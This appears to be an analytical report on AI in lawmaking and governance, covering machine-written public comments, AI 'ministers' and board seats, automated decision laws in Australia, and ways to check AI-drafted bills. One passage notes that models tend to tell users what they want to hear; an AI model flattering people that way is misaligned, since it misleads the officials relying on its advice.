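Weiss's experiment can also support the use of AI. Courts had blocked similar Medicaid plans in three states, partly because officials had ignored comments showing that the plans would defeat the programme's purpose. Many of Weiss's machine-written comments made the kinds of argument that had won those cases. A patient in Boise with no lawyer could use a chatbot in the same way, to turn an objection based on real experiences into a point that the government has to answer.

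*Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking* calls the alarm over fake comments "over-wrought" and based on a misunderstanding of what the comment process is for. If agencies collect comments for their information and arguments, not as votes, a million copies of a bad argument should count no more than one, and who or what wrote a comment matters little.

That works better for a federal agency that must give written reasons than for the board in southern California. The board's members are elected or appointed politicians, so they have good reason to care how many people object. Klink clearly thought numbers mattered, since he said the emails made "a massive difference in turning the tide", and the broadband industry paid for volume for the same reason.

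AI drafting also helps organised interests less than one might expect, because companies could always afford to have letters written. Broadband for America paid for names, and CiviClick's main asset seems to have been its database. AI therefore helps most with writing the letter, which ordinary people found hardest, as long as officials still believe the letters. A North Carolina commissioner who has replied to a forged email has a reason to doubt the next genuine one, and that harms people who have no other way to reach a commissioner.

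### Remedies and what they cost

Each of the main remedies would have worked in some of these cases and failed in others.

| | Calderoli's amendments | Net neutrality comments | Southern California emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking who the sender is | No use, because everyone knew | Would stop most fakes | Would stop emails sent without consent |
| Limiting texts per sender | Would work | Little use, because each false name is a new sender | Little use, for the same reason |
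| Grouping similar texts | Would work | Would work on copied text | Would help only if the board ignored the total |
| Rejecting texts | Worked | Possible for obvious fakes, such as ten comments from "Elvis Presley" | A spokeswoman knew of no clear rule against AI-written comments |

The spokeswoman's remark comes from ZDNet Korea's *AI로 정부 정책에 영향력 행사...美 대기질 규제안 부결*.

Identity checks address the fraud most directly, and the southern California district is considering a secure website for comments. But they can also exclude many genuine people. If the district had counted only the senders who confirmed their emails, it would have kept two out of 172. Asking people to click a link when they send a comment would lose far fewer of them than an enquiry afterwards, but it would still lose some. Some US agencies accept anonymous comments, which protects people such as an employee reporting that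 a factory ignores the existing rule. Weiss recommended CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. These are less trouble for people than identity checks, but they were designed for weaker programs than today's, and they do not stop a person from using someone else's name.

Limits on the number of submissions suit parliaments, where everyone knows who the members are. Grasso pointed out that Italy's lower house already let each party pick out its most important amendments, with larger parties allowed more. This stops a flood of amendments, but it gives the fewest to the smallest parties, which have few other ways to influence a bill.

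Grouping keeps every proposal under consideration in some form. It disadvantages members who like one amendment in a group and dislike another, a small version of the problem with omnibus bills. Grouping also depends on the texts being alike. Calderoli's amendments differed by a letter, so a computer could have reduced them to a short list for the Senate to vote on, which would have been fairer than refusing them all unread. But a language model could write 5,000 amendments that each propose a real change. Voting on them at a minute each would take 83 hours, and grouping would not shorten the list much.

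The remaining option is the chair's power to reject amendments, but it leaves the decision to the chair's discretion. The Local called Grasso's ruling a victory for the prime minister, Matteo Renzi, and a less scrupulous chair could use the same power against 100 serious amendments. A limit that all parties agree on before anyone knows which bill it will affect would be harder to abuse.

Senator Zanda of the Democratic Party, who supported Grasso, had an older remedy. He wanted senators to table only amendments they had personally written, read and signed. The writing and reading would be hard to enforce, but signing by hand takes time. At five seconds each, signing 82 million amendments would take about 13 years without a break, and a senator who signed for eight hours could manage 5,760. A few determined senators could still cause a serious delay.

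Prosecuting people who use others' names without consent puts no burden on genuine commenters, but it is slow. New York's attorney general reported more than three years after the FCC had voted, and the companies that paid for the campaign faced no penalty because nobody could show that they knew about the misuse.

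## AI systems given seats on boards and in cabinets

Most AI systems that help write laws and strategies hold no official post, and whoever signs the result is responsible for it. But a few governments and companies have announced AI systems as ministers, cabinet advisers or board members. These announcements tend to overstate the systems' legal powers, so the decrees, statutes and company rules behind them are a better guide to what the systems can do.

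### Albania's virtual minister

On 11 September 2025 Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, presented a new cabinet that included Diella, a chatbot with an animated human face. According to an AFP report in Dawn, Diella would decide all public tenders, in which companies compete for government contracts, and make them "100-percent corruption-free". The Greek newspaper Ta Nea reported that Rama later told the New York Times that technology has no friends and does not fear reprisals. He called Albania a country of cousins, where fair dealing is difficult.

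Diella had already been helping people find services on e-Albania, the government's online portal, since January 2025. AKSHI, the state's information technology agency, had built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

The legal documents went less far than the announcement. The president's decree of 12 September appointed Rama and gave him "responsibility for the creation and functioning" of the virtual minister, Diella, as quoted by The Independent. A second decree three days later appointed the cabinet and repeated the arrangement. The German broadcaster DW pointed out that Diella was not listed separately among the appointments. The government's website nevertheless described it as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, as quoted in JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. When Diella first addressed parliament, Rama had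 to give it some of his speaking time, according to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*.

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the passages about Diella. On 8 October 2026 a majority of the judges rejected the request, as reported in Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026). The court has three powers that might have applied, and it found that none of them did:

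- It can review general rules, but the decrees were addressed to one person, Rama.
- It can settle disputes between institutions over their powers, but the 39 members had not lost any power of their own.
- It can review whether an office-holder was eligible, but Diella did not hold an office.

The rules on who can be a minister did not apply to Diella because, legally, it wasn't one. In its full reasons, published in November, the court described it as a platform with no legal personality that helps process data on tenders, according to 24 ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën"* (2026). Two judges dissented, arguing that a minister must be a human being who carries political and legal responsibility, and that calling software a minister was more than a matter of image.

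The majority did state, as general principles, that AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers and that responsibility always stays with the official or body that holds the power by law. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the court also wanted a clear legal framework, human oversight and a way to suspend a system if someone might have tampered with its data. Albania had little of this in December 2025, when the Albanian civil society groups KShH and SCiDEV (2025) found that the existing instruments gave technical guidance but no clear legal duties or mechanism for supervision.

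The ruling suggests that if a losing bidder sued over a contract awarded on Diella's recommendation, the public body awarding it would have to defend the choice. Rama is responsible for the system as a whole, but the decree doesn't say who would be responsible for a particular award. A year after the announcement, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reported that no named person was legally responsible for Diella's acts and that Diella had no staff or budget.

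Diella's role in tenders was also still in development. An undated video message from Diella, reproduced in 24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, gave the government's own figures for its help-desk work, which were more than 3 million interactions with citizens and help in issuing over 160,000 documents. The message described its task in procurement as "contributing" to a transformation, which is much less than making every decision.

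Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating AKSHI over allegedly rigged tenders. According to 24 ore's *OCCRP* (2026), which summarises an investigation by a network of reporters, the contract for developing Diella was not among the suspect ones. The case still shows a weakness in Rama's argument, because an official can rig a tender before any bids arrive by writing a specification that only one company can meet. A program that applied the specification impartially would then choose that company.

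Diella has the face of the actor Anila Bisha, who says she agreed to appear as the portal's assistant but not as a minister. Shehu (2026) reported in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that Bisha had sued for €1 million. A court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella but allowed Bisha's case to continue.

By September 2026 Rama sounded much more cautious. He told the UN General Assembly that no machine has democratic legitimacy and that every decision affecting the public needs a legal mandate, a human institution and a name behind it (quoted in Zëri's *Rama*, 2026). The Constitutional Court said much the same two weeks later.

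### Posts in the Gulf, Kazakhstan and Hong Kong

In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, announced that a "National AI System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. It would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state companies, analysing decisions as they were made. The system could not be a full member of the cabinet because the constitution requires ministers to be citizens. The human ministers remain responsible for what they adopt.

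This adviser may matter more than Diella. In April 2025 the UAE had already set up an office to use AI in drafting and revising laws, which the government hoped would make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster. Ministers could soon have AI helping to draft a law and AI advising them on whether to approve it, and both might make the same mistakes.

In early 2024, International Holding Company (IHC), a large Abu Dhabi conglomerate, announced an AI board observer called Aiden Insight. Observers attend board meetings and may speak but do not vote, and company law generally lets the company decide their rights, so IHC's description was accurate. Aiden Insight was developed by G42, an AI company that shared a chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, with IHC, so a director who wanted an independent opinion might reasonably look elsewhere. Board discussions are private, so outsiders can't tell whether Aiden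 Insight has changed any decision.

In October 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board as a voting member. The fund said it had trained SKAI on its internal rules and on board decisions going back to 2008. But under Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies, only a natural person can be a board member. Unless the fund's own statute makes an exception, SKAI's vote is only advice, even though the directors record it as a vote.

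Even a valid vote would rarely change a decision. If nine human directors split five to four, a tenth vote could produce a tie, but it couldn't change the result of a wider split. Boards usually agree before they vote, so SKAI's influence would come mainly from what directors learned from it beforehand. A system that learned from the board's old decisions may also tend to agree with the board.

The oldest case is from Hong Kong, where Deep Knowledge Ventures, a small investment firm, announced in May 2014 that a program called VITAL had joined its board and would vote on investments in biotechnology companies. VITAL examined data such as a company's clinical trials, patents and previous funding. Hong Kong law did not recognise it as a director, and Dmitry Kaminskiy, a senior partner, later said the firm treated it as an observer. He also said the board had agreed not to invest in anything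 VITAL did not support.

| System | Announced as | What the law supports | Who answers for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diella, Albania | Minister deciding tenders | Publicity, with a data tool still in development | Rama for the system, the contracting body for each award |
| National AI System, UAE | Cabinet adviser | Adviser | Human ministers |
| SKAI, Kazakhstan | Voter | Adviser, unless a special rule applies | Human directors |
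| Aiden Insight, IHC | Observer | Observer | Human directors |
| VITAL, Hong Kong | Voter | Observer | Human directors |

An AI system can have more power than its legal status suggests. VITAL had no legal status, but the firm's rule gave it a veto. If the human partners liked 20 companies and VITAL rejected 12 of them, it would have decided more of those cases than most human directors ever do, and the partners would still have signed all eight investments. The partners kept formal authority but gave up much of their real authority.

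### Why directors and ministers have to be people

Delaware, like Kazakhstan, requires directors to be natural persons, and Germany has the same rule for the managers who run its public companies. Hong Kong allows a private company to have another company as a director if at least one director is human.

Rules that reserve these seats for natural persons ensure that somebody can be held responsible. Courts can fine, ban or imprison a director, and a parliament can question a minister and vote the government out. None of this works on a program, and its developer has no duty to the company's shareholders or the country's voters. The rules do much less to keep people in control, because a human director who always votes as a program recommends still meets the requirement.

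### Companies without human members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has proposed a way for software to act through a company that has no people in it. It uses the American limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can write most of its rules themselves in an operating agreement. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. A person sets up an LLC and is its only member.
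2. The operating agreement requires the LLC to do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The person leaves and nobody replaces them, but the agreement stays in force.

The program would then control a company that can own property, make contracts and sue. The program would have no legal rights of its own and would only be using the company's.

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written on the regulation of AI, objected that Bayern had misread the statutes, which were not meant to let an LLC continue indefinitely without members. Several American states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern has suggested avoiding this by having two LLCs own each other, so that each always has a member. A court might well reject that arrangement, since a legislature that dissolves LLCs without members is unlikely to have wanted them to escape the rule this way.

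The law professor Lynn LoPucki thought that companies run by algorithms were legally possible, and found this alarming. Criminals could use them, and there might be nobody to imprison. Because a business can choose where to register, only one state would need to allow them. Creditors could still seize such a company's assets, but this would not deter a program whose decisions did not take that loss into account.

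Bayern's idea would do little to put software into these posts. An LLC is not a natural person, so it cannot be a Delaware director or an Albanian minister. A private company in Hong Kong could in principle appoint a software-run company to its board alongside one human. The software would then have a real vote, which VITAL did not.

### Whether the posts are only symbolic

The legal documents mostly support the view that these posts are symbolic. No Albanian ministry lost any powers to Diella, and a year later its main job was still in development. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) cites an expert who considered Diella little more than promotion for the government.

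Others worry that such posts accustom people to AI holding office, even if the systems do nothing useful. Predictions that governments will one day drop the human signature depend on voters accepting the change, and voters who grew up with an AI "minister" on the government website may find it less strange. The court left the title in place, and its reasoning makes a similar title hard to challenge. One judge agreed with the result but warned that deciding more points than necessary could obstruct later cases.

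There is little direct evidence that people are getting used to AI systems holding these seats. The response in Albania so far looks more like resistance, since Diella provoked a constitutional case, a lawsuit and a speech in which its own sponsor insisted on human responsibility. I am more concerned about boards such as Samruk-Kazyna's. Outsiders are unlikely to object if a fund records an AI system's vote at each meeting, and after a few years of harmless votes, a proposal to make them legally binding could seem like a minor change.

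### Whether a named post is easier to scrutinise

An AI system with a title may be more open to scrutiny than an official who uses a chatbot without disclosing it. South African officials' use of ChatGPT on the national AI policy came to light only because of the invented references. Diella's role in Albania was public, so opponents could go to court, journalists could examine the agency that built it, and judges had to decide who is responsible when officials use AI. Their answer also applies to officials who don't disclose that they use it.

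But most of this scrutiny concerned Diella's title, face and builder. Nobody could test how it chose between bidders, because it had no known record of doing so. The 39 members of parliament also lost their challenge without a ruling on whether software may be called a minister. A title can make scrutiny harder if it lets a government deflect questions to the software. In parliament, Diella said that being called unconstitutional had hurt it, which shifted attention from Rama's decree to the chatbot's feelings.

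Giving an AI adviser a seat on a board could make its advice easier to review. The secretary can record what it recommended at a meeting and whether the directors followed it, and a court or an auditor can read the minutes later. If a director instead asks a chatbot about the same papers at home, the company has no such record.

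## What happens to offices whose approval becomes a formality

Office-holders can keep a legal power long after they have stopped using it. This has happened to monarchs and to American presidential electors, and their histories give some evidence on whether approval lasts once it becomes a formality. The comparison with AI drafting is my own.

### Royal assent

A bill becomes an Act of the British Parliament only when the monarch agrees to it. According to the House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders and guide to the Proceedings*, a monarch last refused in 1708, when Queen Anne turned down a bill on the militia in Scotland. The monarch can still legally refuse, but UK Parliament's glossary entry *Royal Assent* calls assent a formality.

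Walter Bagehot, editor of The Economist, explained in *The English Constitution* (1867) how an office survives when its approval becomes a formality. He divided the constitution into "dignified" parts, such as the Queen, which win people's loyalty, and "efficient" parts, such as the cabinet, which do the governing. He thought the Queen would have to sign her own death warrant if both Houses sent it to her. He also thought the monarchy worked as a disguise that let the real rulers change without most people noticing.

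Royal assent has probably lasted partly because it hardly delays a bill, so abolishing it would save little time. Abolishing a minister's approval would also save little time if that approval had become a formality.

In Bagehot's account, the British monarch kept some influence through the rights to be consulted, to encourage and to warn. A minister who never overrules an AI draft could similarly still ask questions about it. But a minister who has stopped reading drafts has little of the experience that might make a prime minister listen to a monarch who has reigned for decades.

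### When someone refuses

In 2008 Grand Duke Henri of Luxembourg announced that for reasons of conscience he would not approve a bill to legalise euthanasia. The prime minister, Jean-Claude Juncker, also opposed the bill but thought parliament should have the last word, according to *Luxembourg*, a report by the Italian news agency SIR. On 11 December, days after the refusal became public, the Chamber of Deputies voted 56 to 0, with one abstention, to amend the constitution. As JURIST's *Luxembourg parliament limits monarch's legislative role* (2008) explains, the Grand Duke had until then both sanctioned and promulgated laws, and the amendment left him only the power to promulgate them. The Grand Duke still signs laws to announce them, but his signature no longer means that he agrees to them. A petition against the change attracted 796 of the 25,000 signatures it needed, and the deputies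 confirmed the amendment the following March.

Belgium had dealt with a similar refusal differently. In 1990 King Baudouin, Henri's uncle, would not sign a law on abortion. SIR reports that parliament declared him temporarily unable to rule so that the law could pass. The king kept his power of assent, so an office doesn't always lose its power when its holder refuses to sign.

In the United States, each state appoints electors to cast the formal votes for president. In 2016 several electors in Washington state broke their pledge to vote for Hillary Clinton, who had won the state, and Washington fined them $1,000 each. Three of them challenged the fines in court. According to SCOTUSblog's *Chiafalo v. Washington*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously in July 2020 that a state may enforce such a pledge. In the court's opinion, *Chiafalo v. Washington* (2020), Justice Elena Kagan relied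 on a long tradition in which electors "are not free agents". Washington's electors still vote, but they can now vote only as pledged, because a 2019 state law allows Washington to remove an elector who breaks the pledge and appoint another, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism.

These cases suggest that a formal power to refuse approval can last as long as nobody uses it, and that a holder who does use it may lose it. I argued earlier that legislators had the strongest reason to abolish ministers' approval if ministers kept overruling the AI. Luxembourg's experience suggests that one prominent refusal can be enough. The evidence is thin, because these are a few famous cases and offices that disappeared without a quarrel are harder to find. Washington also had its fines in place before electors broke their pledges in 2016, so only its 2019 law could have been a reaction to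 them.

Suppose a minister has signed every AI-drafted regulation for ten years and then blocks one. The approval regains some meaning if the public thinks the minister was right, but if the refusal looks like a whim, legislators have an excuse to take away the power to refuse. A minister who expects the second reaction may decide to sign after all. If the minister can keep that power only by never using it, the approval is nominal in practice.

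### Where the comparison breaks down

When British monarchs lost real authority, it went to ministers whom voters could dismiss. Luxembourg's amendment moved the Grand Duke's share of lawmaking to elected deputies, and Washington State punished presidential electors who departed from the voters' choice. The people who ended these powers could say they were acting for the voters. If ministers stop affecting what they sign, real authority passes to a model, the company that supplies it, or the officials who write its instructions, and voters can't directly dismiss any of them.

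Empty approval is more harmful when it comes from a minister than from a monarch. A royal signature on a bad law misleads few people, because most know that Parliament made the law. If a minister's signature hid a model's choices, it would be a disguise in Bagehot's sense, and it would work against voters. They could vote the minister out, but the next minister would sign whatever the same model wrote.

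AI drafting may also make the approval harder to abolish. Luxembourg's deputies took the power to approve laws from an unelected duke, but legislators who abolished a minister's approval would be replacing someone they can question with a program they can't. Governments that like the convenience of AI drafting would also have good reason to keep the signature, since it preserves the appearance of control. So I expect empty signatures on important laws to outlast any attempt to remove them.

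Henri objected on grounds of conscience, and he had no department to tell him whether the bill would work. A minister who still had good officials, however, could refuse because the draft contained a mistake, so losing the power to refuse would remove a check on errors.

### Australian laws that let a computer decide

Legislatures have already removed human sign-off from many routine decisions. These decisions concern individuals rather than whole laws or plans, but they show how removal works in practice. Australia's parliament has done this explicitly since 2001, when a new section of its social security law allowed the head of a department to arrange for computer programs to make decisions. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) counted 46 instances of such provisions in Acts of parliament, covering matters such as migration, biosecurity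 and aged care. Most of the systems follow simple rules, like calculating a payment from a formula in the statute.

The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the government's legislation, sets out the current approach. A computer may make a decision under legislation only if the legislation expressly allows it. The legislation must also nominate a natural person, by position or title, and normally provides that the computer's decision "is taken to be made" by that person. This wording treats the program's output as an official's decision, which avoids the problem of the tax office's letter that nobody had decided to send.

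A signature usually means that the same person makes a decision and answers for it, but here someone answers for a decision that nobody made. The head of a welfare department could be responsible for a million payments without having seen one. By the definition used here, that is formal removal, even though the law still names a responsible human. The guidance also leaves a gap, because an agency with its own legal personality can be the nominee, and then the law need not name a human at all.

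A statute could apply the same technique to the self-updating schedule of charges mentioned earlier, making the minister answerable for figures that no one had signed.

The Attorney-General's Department includes among its examples of automation a process in which a computer recommends a decision and a human signs it with little or no analysis of their own. It suggests that automation with a large enough effect on the outcome may need the same safeguards as a decision made entirely by computer. I think this is right, because if the safeguards covered only decisions that no human had signed, an office could avoid them by having someone sign without reading.

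### Reform after Robodebt

In July 2023, the royal commission on Robodebt, the unlawful automated welfare debt scheme, recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation, with a clear way to seek review, plain explanations on departmental websites, and algorithms open to independent experts. It also proposed a body to audit automated decisions. The government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

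No such framework exists yet. The government consulted on one from November 2024 to January 2025. In August 2025, the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* described it as still under consideration. In July 2026 the government again gave the Attorney-General the job of developing it, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes a single standard for the whole government, with human oversight and a power to override for high-risk decisions. The government was unlikely to support the bill and said its own consultations were continuing, according to *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026). OPAX, a parliamentary tracker, lists the bill as still before parliament,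 with no formal vote recorded (*Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026).

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. A government bill would let the chief executive of the agency that runs it use computer programs even where the law calls for discretion, an evaluative judgement or "a state of mind". In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission to a Senate inquiry, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) said they believed this was unprecedented in Australian law. Such a clause could remove by statute an official's duty to consider a decision personally, because the program's output would replace the official's own thinking.

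They had several more specific objections:

- The minister could add further provisions to the list by legislative instrument, without a new Act.
- Only the chief executive could replace a wrong automated decision, and could not delegate that power.
- The government's explanatory memorandum called human oversight of the final decision an appropriate check, but nothing in the bill required staff to provide it.
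- The chief executive would have to write an operating procedure for automating evaluative decisions, but parliament could not disallow it.

The limit on who may correct decisions could matter a great deal. If a hypothetical program made 100,000 decisions a year and got 1 per cent wrong, the chief executive would have to replace about four every working day. Brennan and colleagues are critics of the bill, but their worry about a bottleneck seems justified.

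The House of Representatives made one change to the automation clauses, requiring the chief executive to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill*, 2026). The House also required an independent review of the whole package in 2029. *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), from the same department, lists no further changes on automation in the Senate. Parliament passed the bill on 19 August, and the Governor-General gave it royal assent on the monarch's behalf the next day (NDIS, 2026).

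Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed a general ban on significant decisions made solely by automated means. It allows such decisions subject to safeguards, but keeps the general ban for those that use sensitive data. The European Commission proposed a narrower relaxation of the EU's equivalent rule in November 2025.

Australian senators have tried to let humans override a tool used in aged care. Since November 2025 the government has required assessors to use the tool, which decides how much funding an older person qualifies for, and they could not override its result. Some people whose health had worsened were classified for less support. iTnews reports 834 requests for internal review and an investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, and that the Senate passed a bill to let humans override the tool. The government later allowed some corrections, but Kate Chaney complains that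 these cover only "clearly incorrect" cases. In late November 2026 a Senate committee was still asking for a proper power to override, according to *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight* on the news aggregator Head Topics.

So people can win back human decision-making after losing it, though a year of complaints about aged-care funding restored only part of it. Mistakes in that funding were also easier to spot than mistakes in most laws, because an individual pensioner could see that the result was wrong.

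### Signs of drift towards removal

Outside observers could watch for four developments to judge whether leaders' approval is disappearing. They can see all four, but not what a minister is thinking while signing a draft.

| Sign | Nearest example | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by lapse of time | Most British regulations become law without a vote unless Parliament objects within a fixed period | The practice is much older than AI, and a minister still signs them |
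| Waivers of review for AI-drafted texts | The US Department of Transportation's 30-day target for drafts | It shortens review but exempts no draft from it |
| Penalties or bans on overriding | Washington's electors, and Australia's aged-care assessors | Neither applies to ministers, legislators or directors |
| Laws that dispense with a named decision-maker | Australian drafting guidance that lets an agency stand in for a person | It covers decisions under a statute, and someone still runs the agency |

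The NDIS law has another kind of decision by lapse of time. If the agency does not decide within 90 days whether to reassess someone's support, the request counts as refused, and the person can then seek a review. This deadline lets people challenge the agency's silence. If an AI-drafted regulation instead took effect unless the minister objected by a deadline, the minister's silence would count as agreement.

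I would give the most weight to bans on overriding, because approval by lapse of time at least leaves the minister free to object. A ban keeps the human in the role but makes the approval a formality by law, as Washington did with its electors. The NDIS may be moving toward a similar ban. Brennan and colleagues cite press reports that under its new assessment model, staff could no longer amend the plan a software tool generates, only request another assessment with different inputs. An agency spokesperson denied that the tool was an automated system because trained people would carry out the assessments, but those people would be supplying inputs to a decision they couldn't change.

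The closest examples are mostly weak evidence of what will happen to leaders. Australian statutes first automated calculations, and 25 years later the government sought to automate judgements. That fits the prediction that human approval would be removed gradually, starting with minor decisions. But it doesn't show that ministers' approval will be removed too. Governments automated these decisions because there were far too many for people to make individually, whereas a cabinet handles at most a few thousand a year.

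Some drift may also be invisible. Australia's information regulator examined the websites of 23 agencies with legal permission to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so, iTnews reports. None had published guidelines on how they used the technology. An agency can stop overruling its software without telling anyone, whereas a new statute leaves a public record.

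## Checks for leaders who approve drafts they cannot read in full

A minister who can't read a whole bill can still learn a good deal about it if other people check it first. But in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Jordan Ascher argues that an agency should not use a language model where checking the output would take about as much effort as doing the analysis, or more. He also thinks staff's capacity to review should limit how much an agency uses models at all.

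### When checking costs as much as the work

Ascher gives the example of an agency lawyer checking a model's conclusions about a proposed rule. The lawyer can check a conclusion that the rule is consistent with one court case by reading the case. It is much harder to check a conclusion that the rule is consistent with all relevant precedent. If the model lists 12 cases and describes each correctly, the lawyer could confirm all 12 in a day and still not know whether a thirteenth forbids the rule. Finding out would mean searching the case law, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

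The same lawyer can check a reported problem more easily. If the model's output cites a conflict with a particular judgment, the lawyer can read that judgment and see whether the conflict exists. Models are therefore more useful for finding objections than for assuring a minister that there are none.

A department with five lawyers who each spend 20 hours a week checking drafts, at half an hour a page, can check 200 pages a week. A model working at the speed ChatGPT wrote the Porto Alegre bill writes that many in an hour. On Ascher's view, the department should still produce no more than 200 pages a week. The US Department of Transportation's 30-day target bases the pace on a deadline instead of review capacity.

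Ascher's comparison between checking and doing has a weakness when staff have lost their skills. A department without engineers can't do a safety analysis at all, but checking one is only very hard, so a literal reading of the comparison would let the department use the AI's analysis. The limit on capacity rules this out, because a department with nobody who can check a safety analysis has no capacity to review one.

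### Looking up citations automatically

The easiest check is to run a program that extracts every reference from a draft, searches library catalogues and legal databases for each one, and lists those it can't find for a person to review. For a bill, the program can also test whether each cross-reference points to a section that exists and whether the text uses the terms it defines.

This check would catch most invented sources. It could also flag references that the text never cites, which would have exposed the reference list attached to South Africa's immigration paper. It would raise some false alarms over old books and unpublished reports, but a clerk can deal with those.

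Automated citation checking is much weaker against errors of meaning. Business Day's *AI policy fiasco shows why oversight matters* (2026) quotes lawyers at the South African firm Webber Wentzel, who worry more about "a real case cited with the wrong court" or a finding that the draft slightly misdescribes. A program with a good database can catch the wrong court, but usually not the misdescribed finding. A clean report could do harm if reviewers take it as a reason not to read the judgments.

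### Reading a random sample

A close reading of a few claims can find errors that no program will. Suppose a draft makes 500 factual claims and 2 per cent of them, or ten, are false. A reviewer picks 50 claims at random and checks each against its source. The chance that the first false claim is not among the 50 is 450/500. Given that, the chance that the second isn't either is 449/499, and so on for all ten:

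(450/500) × (449/499) × … × (441/491) ≈ 0.345

So the reviewer misses all ten about a third of the time. Larger samples do better, at ten minutes a claim:

| Claims checked | Time | Chance of missing all ten false claims | Chance of missing one particular false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 hours | 34.5% | 90% |
| 100 | 17 hours | 10.5% | 80% |
| 130 | 22 hours | 4.8% | 74% |

A department could do the check in the third row for any important bill, since it takes one person about three working days. But a sample of 50 claims with no errors doesn't rule out errors in the rest of the draft. A draft with 27 false claims would produce such a sample slightly more than 5 per cent of the time.

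As the last column shows, a sample usually misses a single serious mistake. A department can reduce the risk by checking every figure that sets a limit, penalty, deadline or sum of money, and sampling only the remaining claims. If the draft has 60 such figures, checking them all adds ten hours.

Someone outside the drafting team should pick the sample of claims to check, and only after the text is final. Otherwise the drafters can take particular care over the claims they expect the reviewer to check. Sampling also will not reveal what the draft leaves out.

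### Having someone argue against the draft

To find omissions, a reviewer can ask a second AI system or a separate team of people to attack the draft. Ascher suggests asking a model for substantial counterarguments before it reaches a conclusion, because models tend to tell users what they want to hear. He also suggests asking a model the same question more than once, since different answers reveal uncertainty. He thinks matching answers justify more confidence, but a model can make the same mistake every time.

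Experiments give some evidence on whether debate between AI systems helps people judge matters beyond their expertise. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people recruited online judged factual claims about COVID-19. Some held mainstream scientific views and others were sceptical. The paper compared debates between AI systems with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argued for one side. Both mainstream and sceptical participants judged more accurately after a debate.

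People were less accurate when the single adviser argued against what they already believed (58.7 per cent) than when it agreed with them (62.8 per cent). For people with mainstream views, accuracy fell from 65.5 per cent when it agreed to 52.6 per cent when it disagreed. The single adviser also tended to make people more confident, whether or not they were right.

This is a warning for a minister who asks one chatbot for a second opinion. A minister who starts with the correct view but little expertise resembles the people whose accuracy fell most. Hearing two sides seems safer, but the claims tested had known answers, whereas many questions in a bill, such as who should bear a cost, have none. A debate also tests only the points the debaters raise.

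It may also matter whether a person or an AI model judges the debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report a difference in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. If the result holds for policy work, a department that has two models argue over a clause should have a person decide which one won. Using a weaker model as the judge would save time but lose the benefit of the debate.

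A human team costs more than an AI critic but is less likely to share the drafting model's mistakes, and it can call the people a clause would affect. The team also needs a reason to find fault, so a department could pay outside lawyers for each serious error they find.

### Approving aims and options before any text exists

Under staged approval, the minister approves a page of aims and then chooses among options before officials ask a model for legal text. The bill comes with a table showing which approved decision each clause carries out.

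With this method, leaders can notice a missing option more easily in a two-page list than in a 600-page bill that contains only the chosen option. They can also spot any clause that matches no decision. The AI clause in the 2025 budget bill might have stood out if House leaders had listed every clause unrelated to tax, spending or the border.

Checking the draft against the options paper fails if the same model wrote both, because an option left out of the paper will also be missing from everything that follows. The minister can guard against this by asking at least one person with an interest in the subject to add an option before seeing the model's list. The check also misses detailed choices. A minister may approve "replacement within a reasonable time" and never learn that the draft sets the limit at 30 days.

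The evidence for staged approval is mostly indirect. Aghion and Tirole argue that directors who get involved too late have to rubber-stamp decisions, and research has found that people who oversee AI agents need to see more than the end result.

### Named owners, disclosed prompts and outside bodies

A department can name one official for each part of a draft to vouch that they have checked it and can explain it. Reviewers are then less likely to leave the checking to each other, as they seem to have done in South Africa. Executives do something similar when they certify their company's accounts. If the named official has only a day to check 200 pages, the method does little more than decide in advance who will be blamed for mistakes.

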